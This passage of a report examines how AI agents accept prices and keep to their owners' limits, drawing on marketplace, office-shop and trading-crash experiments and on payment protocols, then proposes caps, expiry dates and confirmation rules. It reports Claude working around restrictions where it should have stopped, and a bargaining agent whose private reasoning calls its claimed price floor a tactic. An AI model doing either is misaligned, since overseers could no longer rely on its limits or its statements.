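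Consumer law may override even a clear clause, and Section 10 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* protects individuals whatever the contract says. A right to cancel is also of little use once the goods have gone or the customer has spent the money. In *Quoine*, the exchange still controlled the accounts and could take the bitcoin back within a day, although it turned out to have no right to do so. A laboratory that had already paid $2.8 million in refunds and compensation would have to recover the money from its customer, even if a court agreed that the order wasn't binding.

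## AI agents as buyers, sellers and holders of their owners' limits

A numerical limit in a contract helps only if the buyer's agent checks it and acts on it. Researchers have begun to observe AI agents buying, selling and trading, and some companies already quote prices to agents. None of these experiments or services has documented an AI agent accepting a deterrent price at scale. But they provide evidence about how carefully agents choose among offers and how well they keep to their owners' limits, and accepting deterrent prices at scale would depend on both.

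### Accepting the first offer

The laboratory's customer was dangerous because it read the terms closely, but *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) found agents that hardly compared offers. The researchers built a simulated market at Microsoft in which some agents bought for customers and others sold for restaurants or contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive priced proposals and pay for one.

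Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the items' average price, and one that missed any was worth nothing. The best choice was therefore the cheapest purchase that met every requirement.

The agents strongly favoured whichever proposal arrived first and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time in some conditions. The bias was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the contractors' market, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

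Longer lists of search results led to worse purchases. When the list grew from 3 businesses to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on the list, although checking an offer takes an agent very little effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but the additional contacts didn't improve its choices.

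That makes them less likely to find one mispriced offer in a long list. It could also make them more likely to accept an absurdly priced offer if it comes first and they have nothing to compare it with. The experiment didn't test this, because the businesses' prices varied around each item's average and the agents knew the average total price for what they wanted. At least one model, the medium-sized open model Qwen3-14b, sometimes bought far too much without any criteria for choosing.

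All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more patiently.

### When a charge works as a refusal

Website owners now quote prices to crawlers, the programs that fetch pages automatically for AI companies and search engines. *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a trial in which a site's owner can let a crawler in free, charge it a flat price per request, or block it. Cloudflare collects the money. If a crawler has no payment arrangement with Cloudflare, charging it has the same effect as blocking it. Cloudflare sees an advantage over an outright block, because the crawler's operator learns that a deal might be possible later.

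Stack Overflow's *Beyond block or allow* (2026) calls this a "yes, if" approach. A deterrent price takes the same form, except that whoever sets it means no. Suppose a newspaper doesn't want AI companies to have its archive, so it charges $5 a page and assumes nobody will pay. The charge keeps out every crawler without an account, but an operator that opens an account and accepts the price gets the pages. The newspaper could have avoided this by blocking crawlers instead.

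A crawler can accept a site's price in two ways. It can request a page, receive a "payment required" response with the price, and request the page again, agreeing to pay. Or it can include a maximum price in its first request. If the site charges that much or less, the crawler gets the page immediately and pays the site's price rather than its maximum.

The maximum applies to each request separately, so it doesn't limit the total bill. Cloudflare charges for every repeat visit and advises operators to track their spending and enforce their own limits. Suppose an operator sets a maximum of $5, assuming that no sensible site would charge that much. If its crawler fetches 100,000 pages from the newspaper at $5 each, the bill is $500,000, even though no request exceeded the maximum. Fetching the same pages again doubles the bill. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare found that more than half of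 legitimate bots' crawling goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit, so much of that money could be spent on content the operator already has.

Cloudflare (2025) lets verified crawlers use one interface to list all the sites that charge crawlers, without sending trial requests. Cloudflare (2026) also lets sites vary their prices from request to request, so a site could charge more as a crawler takes more pages. According to Godberry Studios, the minimum charge is one cent and there is no stated maximum.

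Published figures give little idea of what crawlers pay per visit, because most are for licensing deals and don't translate into a price per page. Digital Content Next (2026) puts News Corp's five-year agreement with OpenAI at an estimated $250 million, and Amazon reportedly pays The New York Times about $20 million a year. TollBit (2026), which sells paywalls for bots, reports that advanced scraping services charge up to $22.50 for 1,000 pages, or 2.25 cents each. A site that charges much more than that gives an AI company a reason to use a scraper instead, if the company is willing to accept the legal risk.

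Many crawlers apparently don't pay. Cloudflare's *The next step for content creators in working with AI bots* states that its customers send over a billion "payment required" responses on an average day, though Godberry Studios points out that these include ordinary responses from online shops. Cloudflare acknowledges that the responses "too often go unheard". Stack Overflow (2026), the programmers' question-and-answer site, worked with Cloudflare to introduce a charge for bots in February, and some reportedly stopped visiting instead of paying. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* also cites TollBit's finding that about 30% of AI bots' scrapes violate sites' written instructions to stay away.

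On this evidence, crawlers that evade a deterrent charge are a bigger concern for site owners than crawlers that pay it. The charge may also be temporary. PPC Land reports that in July 2026 Cloudflare began moving towards payment for content that appears in AI search results, without disclosing any prices.

### Asking prices from a short interview

Crawlers follow fixed payment rules, but the agents in an office market that Anthropic ran in December 2025 could negotiate freely. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), its Claude model interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they would buy or sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's messaging system without asking their owners for approval. In the version whose deals were honored, they closed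 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

A price that someone mentioned in an interview could therefore lead to a sale. To take a hypothetical example, if an employee who didn't want to sell a bicycle had said "$90" to end the discussion, another agent could have bought it. But the $100 budgets kept absurdly high prices out of most agents' reach.

Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each agent had an even chance of using Opus or the smaller Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

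The employees didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku ones. Owners who check an agent's work only when they feel cheated may therefore miss bad deals.

The agent that bought the bicycle began by announcing that it could pay up to $100. In the all-Opus version, the seller's agent asked for about $75 and the two agents settled on $65, so the announcement did no obvious harm. But once a buyer's agent reveals its limit, a seller can aim for that price. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, instructs a buyer's agent never to reveal its limit or accept a price above it.

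Another agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. A spending limit couldn't have prevented this, because the mistake had nothing to do with the price. Another employee let her agent buy itself a single item for under $5, and it bought a bag of 19 ping-pong balls for $3. Her instruction limited both the price and the number of purchases, and the agent kept to it.

Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on price after adjusting for asking prices. Sellers whose agents were told to bargain aggressively got about $6 more for their items, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews.

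### A margin rule and a lenient manager

Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs have also let an AI agent, Claudius, run a small shop for Anthropic's staff. In the first phase, Claudius lost money and sold some goods well below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave Claudius better tools and an AI manager called Seymour Cash. The manager required its own approval for all financial decisions and announced a rule of "No pricing under 50% margin", under which an item that cost the shop $2 would have to sell for at least $4.

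After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the shop gave away half as many items. But the manager approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It refused more than 100, so it must have approved roughly 800 or more. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

A rule about prices doesn't cover refunds. The 50% rule would forbid a $1 discount on the $4 item but allow a full $4 refund, which would cost the shop more. Anthropic noted that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. Like RepricerExpress's minimum prices, the second check was too closely tied to what it was meant to check.

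One employee asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The manager proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If onions cost more than that in January, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if they cost less, the customer would pay the shop. At $1.30 a pound the shop would owe $260, and the proposal did not cap the loss. The manager had also taken the $0.65 price from the middle of a supplier's wholesale range, so the shop could expect no profit on average, let alone a 50% margin.

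Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans trading in onion futures. The manager cancelled the plan once it had this good reason to, but neither agent had looked for a problem.

Procedures helped Claudius more than supervision did. Claudius had tended to quote low prices and optimistic delivery dates for new products. Anthropic prompted it to research cost and delivery time before quoting, and its prices rose, its delivery estimates lengthened, and both became more realistic. The inventory system also began to show what the shop had paid for each item. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but Anthropic changed several things during the same period, so the improvement can't be credited to procedures alone.

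Claudius still couldn't pay suppliers itself. Anthropic withheld a payment tool so that it would have to check with a person before each purchase.

### Limits that the payment system enforces

A limit in an agent's instructions works only if the agent obeys it. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had often worked around restrictions where it should have stopped. A payment system can check the limit itself instead of relying on the agent.

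Google's payment protocol for agents, AP2, can record such limits. Bansal and colleagues explain that Google developed it with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, and that it uses cryptographically signed mandates. The signature on a mandate lets other parties verify what the owner authorised. If a mandate capped spending at $1,000, a payment company that enforced it could refuse a $1,500 payment even if the agent had decided to make it.

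Enforcement doesn't improve a badly chosen limit. If the laboratory's customer had put its $2 million budget into a signed mandate, the $1.5 million order would still have gone through. A mandate that limits only the price of each purchase would, like the crawler's $5 maximum, allow any number of purchases.

### How a few hundred trading agents start a crash

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, looked for enforced limits in 15 published designs for AI trading agents. No design described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond. Seven came with code, and none of it enforced a position limit or a stop-loss outside the model. One release lacked the stop-loss that its paper described. The released code doesn't send orders to a market, so anyone who connects it to a brokerage account would have to add the limits.

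To measure what the missing limits might cost, Wang and Saxena first asked three models from 2026 what they would do with 300 shares in a range of situations. After an unsourced headline said the SEC was investigating the company, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares.

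They then put agents that followed these decisions into a simulated market for a share worth $100. Each agent held 300 shares and made one decision every four minutes, at staggered times. Other traders bought when the price fell below $100. Without AI agents, the fake headline lowered the price by 0.1%. The table shows how often the headline led to a fall of at least 5% when the agents followed DeepSeek's decisions. The other two models' results were within eight percentage points of DeepSeek's.

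| AI agents | Shares they held | Runs with a fall of at least 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 | 2% |
| 150 | 45,000 | 30% |
| 200 | 60,000 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 90,000 or more | 100% |

The speed of the selling mattered more than the number of shares sold. In a separate test without AI agents, a program sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The simulated buyers bought 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price was below $100, so they could match the program's sales once the price had fallen by about $2.50. The price fell by 2.6% on average.

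With 400 agents, about 373 see the headline. They sell roughly 112,000 shares, slightly fewer than the program did, but within four minutes. Buyers can absorb that rate, about 467 shares a second, only if the price falls by about $5.80. The average fall was larger, at 9.6%, partly because each sale in the simulation moves the price more when the market is volatile.

This can happen without any agent knowing about the others. An owner is right that one agent selling 300 shares can't move the market, but hundreds of agents making the same decision within four minutes can.

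Wang and Saxena tested several controls with 400 agents. The next table gives the average size of the largest fall for agents that followed DeepSeek's decisions. It covers the headline, the 120,000-share sale and a crash that other traders start by selling 220,000 shares in five minutes.

| Control | Fake headline | Large sale | Crash started by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
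| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange's price band and five-minute pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Agents need a second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits on each agent | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze on agents' orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The hard limits capped each agent at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it lost 3% of the value of a full position. They kept agents from deepening the crash that others had started. They were less effective in the runs with the headline because most agents sold before losing anything, and 6% of those runs still crashed.

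The freeze stopped all the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. Its drawback was that the agents' own trades could trigger it in quiet periods. With 400 Gemini agents, they did so more than twice an hour.

The outcome depended heavily on what an agent did when it reached its loss limit. When Wang and Saxena replaced the halt with a stop-loss that sold the shares at the same 3% threshold, 400 of 450 simulated shocks ended with the price down by more than half. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past their thresholds, much as small investors' stop-loss orders had driven prices down in May 2010.

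The exchange's pause did not start after the fake headline because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes. The price band is centred on a five-minute average, which fell along with the price, so the price stayed inside the band.

These results depend on the simulated market. When Wang and Saxena doubled the number of other buyers, 200 agents no longer caused a crash, although 400 still did every time. Agents whose decision cycles varied between one and ten minutes spread out their sales, and 400 of them crashed the market in 13% of runs, while 600 did so in 97%. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. Those 1,500 agents equal about 1% of the AI trading accounts that the brokerage Robinhood reported in September 2026, but real accounts don't all hold the same stock or follow the same model.

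### Agents that check first

AI agents are becoming more common as well as faster. The security firm HUMAN Security estimates that traffic from agents that take actions on websites, such as filling in forms, grew about eightyfold (7,851%) in a year (Fortune, 2026). The starting point was small, since PPC Land puts user-requested actions at only 2% of AI bots' activity in September 2025.

Using different models offers limited protection. When Wang and Saxena mixed all three models equally, 200 agents still crashed the market in 92% of headline runs. Giving the agents five different investing styles worked better, cutting the rate to 4% with DeepSeek, but 400 agents still crashed the market every time.

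An AI agent can still doubt what it reads. Wang and Saxena showed the models two famous hoaxes, a 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account and a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, and in 307 of them it answered that the news needed confirmation. The other two models nearly always sold. Gemini was more cautious about the original tweet, which named Barack Obama, and often identified it as the 2013 hoax. When "the President" replaced Obama's name, Gemini sold 96% of the time, so it had probably remembered the hoax rather than judged the claim. All three models sold every time after a fake company press release from 2000.

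Testing options before acting can lead to better choices. In *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Luna chose between two ways to limit a simulated market crash. When it could first test both on a copy of the market, its average loss compared with the better choice fell by 57%.

An agent can also read an explanation that comes with a price. Cloudflare lets site owners add a message to a "payment required" response, such as an address to write to for a licence. The newspaper could say there that its archive isn't for sale to AI companies at any price. An agent that read this might leave or ask its owner what to do, even if its budget covered the $5 charge. But if the newspaper left the charge in place, an agent that ignored the message could still pay and get the pages.

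Agents may also learn to give such statements less weight, because other agents use them as bargaining tactics. In a sample negotiation from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller's trained agent tells a buyer that it can't accept less than the list price, and in its private reasoning it describes this claim as a way to push for profit.

Asking helps only if someone can answer. The onion contract fell through because an employee happened to see it and knew the law. The agent that bought the duplicate snowboard had no way to ask its owner whether he needed another.

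## Rules for setting limits that AI agents may accept

A good limit works even if the agent that encounters it asks no questions and no one is available to answer them. Most of the rules for setting such limits have been tested in markets, often through expensive accidents, but applying them to AI agents is mostly an inference.

### Choosing the number

If a seller would refuse an order at any price, its software should reject the order, as the newspaper could do by blocking crawlers. The 2010 ban on stub quotes partly tested this rule in markets. A seller that always refuses loses an occasional sale it would have welcomed, such as a same-day job at the garage. A seller who would welcome one such sale is making an offer and should decide how many to accept.

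Every price needs a cap on quantity, which DoorDash and the laboratory both lacked. A simple way to set one is

unattended cap = affordable loss / worst loss per unit

Each late result costs the laboratory $5,000 beyond the refund. If the manager can bear losing $25,000 on a night when every machine fails and nobody notices, the software can accept up to five samples on its own. Accepting 20 would risk $100,000.

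Brokers' capital limits apply the same idea to trading. A seller's cap should cover all customers together, because separate limits on each agent didn't prevent every crash in Wang and Saxena's simulation. But customers who arrive late then miss out, even if they need the service more.

Every price also needs an expiry date. One could have removed Binance's old buy orders. In the earlier example of AI agents checking the laboratory's offer 20 times a day, leaving it open for one week instead of 90 days cuts the chance of an acceptance from 83% to 13%. An expiry date helps only if someone rereads the terms before renewing them, because automatic renewal leaves the risk unchanged. Rereading them takes a few minutes each week, and forgetting to renew loses some sales. Nobody seems to have measured how much expiry dates reduce losses, so the case for them rests on this arithmetic and on old orders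 that caused trouble.

Where a reliable outside price exists, a limit should follow it, as US price bands do. Whoever sets the limit also has to decide what happens when that price is missing. B2C2's program substituted a price of 10 bitcoin, and Citigroup's order screen substituted −1. Stopping trading is usually safer than substituting a price, but it can be expensive for someone who has to trade. Under MakerDAO's collateral rule, ether could fall by a third before the collateral no longer covered a loan, and the crash of March 2020 used up most of that margin within hours. A lender in that position might use the last reliable price for a few small sales while staff fix the feed. This compromise is an inference, and no market has tested it.

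Limits also need a clear unit. The *Payment Mandate* in AP2, Google's payment protocol for agents, defines the maximum for one payment as a whole number of cents, but gives 100.50 as an example. It doesn't specify whether a total budget is in dollars or cents, and gives 1000.00 as an example. If one company's software writes a $1,000 budget as 100,000 cents and another company's software reads that number as dollars, the agent can spend $100,000. Citigroup's trader made a similar mistake by typing a dollar amount into a field for index units.

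### Controlling the acceptance

A check works best at the last moment before an order becomes binding. At one broker, clients could pass a price check and then amend the order electronically without being checked again. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds back any AI agent's action that would affect the outside world until it has compared the action with the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the applicable policy. If an agent plans a purchase at noon and its owner cuts the budget at one, this system would stop a payment at two that a check at noon would have allowed.

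A late check is also important for sellers who use the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for purchases through AI agents. According to UCP's *Checkout Capability*, nobody can change a checkout session once it is complete. Shopify, whose software runs online shops, also restricts agents most at checkout. Its *Checkout MCP* lets them revise a shopping cart more often than they can call the checkout.

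UCP requires shops to handle checkouts with deterministic logic. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* likewise requires deterministic code for validation, even at a company that uses a language model to communicate. An agent can't get an exception from such code by arguing, but the code will also reject some unusual orders that a person would have approved for good reason.

Limits on totals should stop the software automatically. Knight had a limit but nothing to enforce it. AP2's budget check rejects any payment that would push the total spent above the maximum, so an agent that has spent $980 of a $1,000 budget can't make a $30 payment. But the budget is optional, as is the maximum number of payments. If an owner allowed repeated payments of up to $5 without setting either limit, the crawler from the earlier example could still run up a $500,000 bill.

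The stop should halt new orders without placing any itself. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, replacing a halt with automatic selling made the crashes far worse. Markets have long used automatic limits on totals, but the evidence for AI agents comes from simulations like this one.

Blocks are better than warnings, as Citigroup's mistaken basket order showed. A block will sometimes stop a large order that the customer wants, so someone other than the person who placed it should be able to release it. This rule probably applies to AI agents too, since Anthropic found Claude working around restrictions when it should have stopped.

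Above a certain size, software should treat an acceptance as a request that a person has to confirm. Currency dealers have a similar practice called last look, though a program usually makes the decision. The person needs to see the quantity and the worst possible loss, which Goldman's message blocks didn't show. If nobody answers, the request should lapse, or an order placed at night will go through unread. The case for using human confirmation against AI buyers is mostly inferred from last look and from what a clerk would notice.

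### Publishing the terms and testing them

Customers should be able to read the confirmation and cancellation rules before they order. Quoine couldn't rely on a rule that it hadn't properly announced. UCP's *Schema Reference* has an optional field for return and refund terms, so an agent doesn't have to search a web page for them. The field can also specify which items each term covers. The drawback of clear terms is that a customer who knows the exact limit can place orders just below it.

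Each limit also needs an owner and a review date. Without them, a temporary change can outlast its purpose, as Citigroup's pandemic threshold did.

The owner can test a limit by asking what would happen if someone accepted it 10,000 times at three in the morning. Under its original terms, the laboratory would lose $49.8 million to a customer who could advance $50 million. The owner can answer the question in a minute, without forecasting how likely such an order is.

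This test misses some problems. A market maker's one-cent bid would pass, because 10,000 sales at that price would make the market maker rich at the sellers' expense. The owner should also ask who else could lose money. It also helps to imagine one acceptance an hour for a year. At that rate, an agent that loses $200 on each mistaken purchase would lose about $1.75 million without ever buying fast enough to look unusual.

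### The laboratory's new policy

The manager is willing to do some rush work at $5,000 a sample, so under the new policy the laboratory keeps that price and refuses everything beyond its capacity.

| Original policy | New policy |
|---|---|
| Next-day results cost $5,000 a sample. | The price is the same. |
| Customers can order any number of samples. | The laboratory takes at most 20 rush samples a day from all customers together, or fewer if its schedule has less room. If the software can't read the schedule, it takes none. |
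| The offer has no end date. | The offer ends at 5 p.m. on Friday unless the manager renews it. |
| The software accepts every order immediately. | The software accepts the first five samples each day immediately. Any order that would take the total above five is a request, and the software rejects requests once accepted and requested samples reach the day's limit. |
| The terms don't mention confirmation. | The laboratory answers overnight requests by 8 a.m. and others within an hour. No answer means no. It charges the customer only after confirming. |
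| The terms don't mention cancellation. | The laboratory can decline a request only because it lacks capacity or doubts that the customer meant to order. Neither side can cancel an accepted order. |
| Every late result earns a refund plus $5,000. | Compensation is the same, but the deadline runs from acceptance or confirmation. |
| Rush ordering never stops. | After two late results in a day, the software stops taking rush orders until the manager restarts it. |
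| Nobody is responsible for reviewing the terms. | The manager reviews them every Friday and after any late result. |

The cap makes the largest difference. The software rejects the purchasing agent's order for 300 samples and accepts at most 20. If the agent orders 20, the laboratory delivers them on time and brings in $100,000 before running costs, instead of losing $1.3 million. If the agent was ordering only to collect the compensation, it places no order and the laboratory loses nothing.

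The confirmation step helps when the schedule is wrong. Suppose some machines fail at 2 a.m., leaving capacity for eight samples, but the schedule still shows room for 20. With only the cap, the laboratory would accept 20, earn $40,000 on the eight it delivers on time and pay $60,000 in compensation for the other 12, losing $20,000 overall. With a confirmation step, the manager sees the broken machines in the morning and offers to run eight. If the customer agrees, the laboratory earns $40,000, which leaves it $60,000 better off than with only the cap.

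The expiry date protects the laboratory from changes that nobody has entered into any system. If it stopped doing rush work but left the offer online with only the cap in place, 20 orders in one day would cost it $100,000 in compensation. It would owe nothing for those orders if the offer had expired the previous Friday.

The new policy also does much better on the three-in-the-morning test. If 10,000 orders for one sample arrive, the software accepts five, holds 15 as requests and rejects 9,980. The laboratory can lose at most $25,000 before someone looks. Without the limit on requests, the manager would find 9,995 requests waiting and might well start approving them without reading them.

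### Objections to confirmation and automatic stops

A firm offer is valuable because the customer can rely on it. Suppose a hospital would lose $20,000 if it planned on next-day results and the laboratory then declined the order. If that happened to one request in ten, the hospital would pay up to $2,000 more for a firm promise. The new policy keeps that value for the first five samples a day, which probably includes most emergencies, but a hospital that needs ten samples a day loses some certainty.

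Sellers could also abuse confirmation to back out of deals they no longer like. The laboratory could hold a request while it looked for someone willing to pay more, as can happen with one-sided last look. Short deadlines and a published list of permitted reasons for declining make this harder. Customers could also ask what share of requests the laboratory declines and whether it later sold those places at a higher price.

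The same danger arises with terms meant to protect people from their own software. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains terms drafted for the European Law Institute (ELI), which has not yet approved them. One version lets a company keep or reject an "unexpected outcome" produced by its own system. For example, a company's agent might unexpectedly buy 1,000 units at $10 when tomorrow's price is equally likely to be $12 or $8. If the company could wait until tomorrow to decide, it would keep the purchase after a rise and reject it after a fall, gaining $1,000 on average at the seller's expense.

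The draft requires prompt notice, which shortens the wait, but it doesn't define "prompt". Companies that use these terms would do well to set a deadline in minutes. US exchanges solved a similar problem by giving traders 30 minutes to complain. In another version, a company that misses the deadline stays bound.

Someone could also trigger an automatic stop on purpose. If requests were free, a rival could make 15 every evening and never pay, which would keep other customers out until morning. The laboratory could prevent most of this by having the customer's bank set aside the money for each request, so a rival would have to tie up $75,000 to block 15 places.

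A stop triggered by a public price is easier to manipulate than one triggered by the owner's own spending or late results, because outsiders can move the price. Stopping one customer or product first does less damage than closing everything. Even a crude stop can be worthwhile. A false alarm that closed rush ordering for a full day would cost the laboratory at most $100,000 in sales, so at least 13 false alarms would be needed to match the loss from the original order.

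The objection that checks slow down honest trade applies much more to people than to software. A program can compare an order with a cap almost instantly, but a customer who orders at midnight may wait eight hours for the manager. Confirmation is worthwhile when

chance of a bad order × loss avoided > cost of checking + profit from customers who leave

Suppose one in 100 large orders would cause the laboratory a $60,000 loss that the manager could prevent by checking the order. Confirming every large order then saves an average of $600 per order. If each check costs $50 of the manager's time and one customer in 50 gives up on an order worth $20,000 in profit, confirmation costs an average of $450 per order and is worthwhile. If one customer in 25 gives up, the cost rises to $850, which is more than confirmation saves. The manager could then accept larger orders automatically, or pay someone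 to answer requests at night.

### When to be bound

A binding commitment is the better choice when the party making it can absorb the worst case and the other side will plan around the promise. The laboratory's first five places should therefore be firm. The laboratory could even advertise them, since a competitor that has to confirm every order can't offer a hospital the same certainty.

A binding limit can also improve a buyer's bargaining position, as Schelling argued. If an agent could prove that its payment system would refuse anything above $50, a seller willing to take $45 would have little reason to hold out for $65. But the seller has to see the limit for this to work, and can then ask for the full $50. AP2 sends the payment mandate to the companies that handle the payment and a separate purchase mandate to the seller. This enforces the owner's limit without revealing it to the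 seller, so an owner who wants to use the limit in bargaining would have to show it some other way.

### What current guidance covers

UK regulators have begun to address AI agents directly. In October 2026, four of them explained how existing law applies to personal agents, in *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) from the DRCF, the forum through which they coordinate digital regulation. The same month, the FCA was planning a framework covering agents' identity and delegated authority, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

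The FCA followed this in November with expectations for financial firms and technology providers. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that firms should work out how to tell that they are dealing with a customer's agent and what that agent is allowed to do, and should consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs at all. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator wants clear limits on agents and has outlined good and poor practice.

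Firms may struggle to learn what an agent is allowed to do. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. AP2's signed mandates would give the bank a record to check. AP2 also supports the case for expiry dates, recommending that a mandate for unsupervised purchases last only as long as the agent needs to finish its task.

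Guidance on automated trading is closer to the market rules that came out of past accidents. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) draws on a review of firms' pre-trade controls. ESMA says it also covers governance, testing and outsourcing, where national supervisors had taken different approaches, and touches on AI. In *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the law firm CMS notes that the briefing isn't binding but advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

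Sellers get less help. UCP lets a shop require additional approval for a large order, with $500 as an example, but the buyer gives that approval. This would help someone whose agent had ordered 300 samples by mistake, but not the laboratory, because a buyer who had noticed the compensation clause would gladly approve. UCP has no status for an order awaiting the seller's approval. The nearest status means that the business is processing the order, and a shop could perhaps use it while somebody checks. Each buyer's checkout session expires after six hours by default, but the shop's price can stay available for longer.

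Research on AI agents has also paid little attention to undoing their mistakes. Of 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 27 offered any way to reverse what an agent had done, and fewer still could reverse an outside action such as a payment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the system needing a matching reverse action for every action it might have to undo. When several agents act at once, reversing one agent's actions may also require coordinating with the others. Some losses can't be reversed at all, such as a night of the laboratory's machine time, even if the laboratory can refund a payment.

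*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that users could agree in advance to reverse a transaction if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. It also warns that owners might then watch their agents less carefully, because whoever runs the reversal system would bear the cost. Exchanges face the same problem when they cancel trades. Preventing the order avoids this problem, which is another reason to focus mostly on caps and late checks.

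The ELI draft comes closest to covering the laboratory, if the laboratory and its customers sign a framework contract before trading. One version of the draft defines an unexpected outcome as an action outside the limits that the contract sets for a system. If the contract allowed the laboratory's software to accept 20 rush samples a day and the software accepted 300, the laboratory could argue that the acceptance didn't bind it. But under another of the draft's terms, each company promises that its software's settings match the contract. If the laboratory wrote the cap into the contract but forgot to program it, it might not have to fill the order but still owe its customer damages for breaking that promise.
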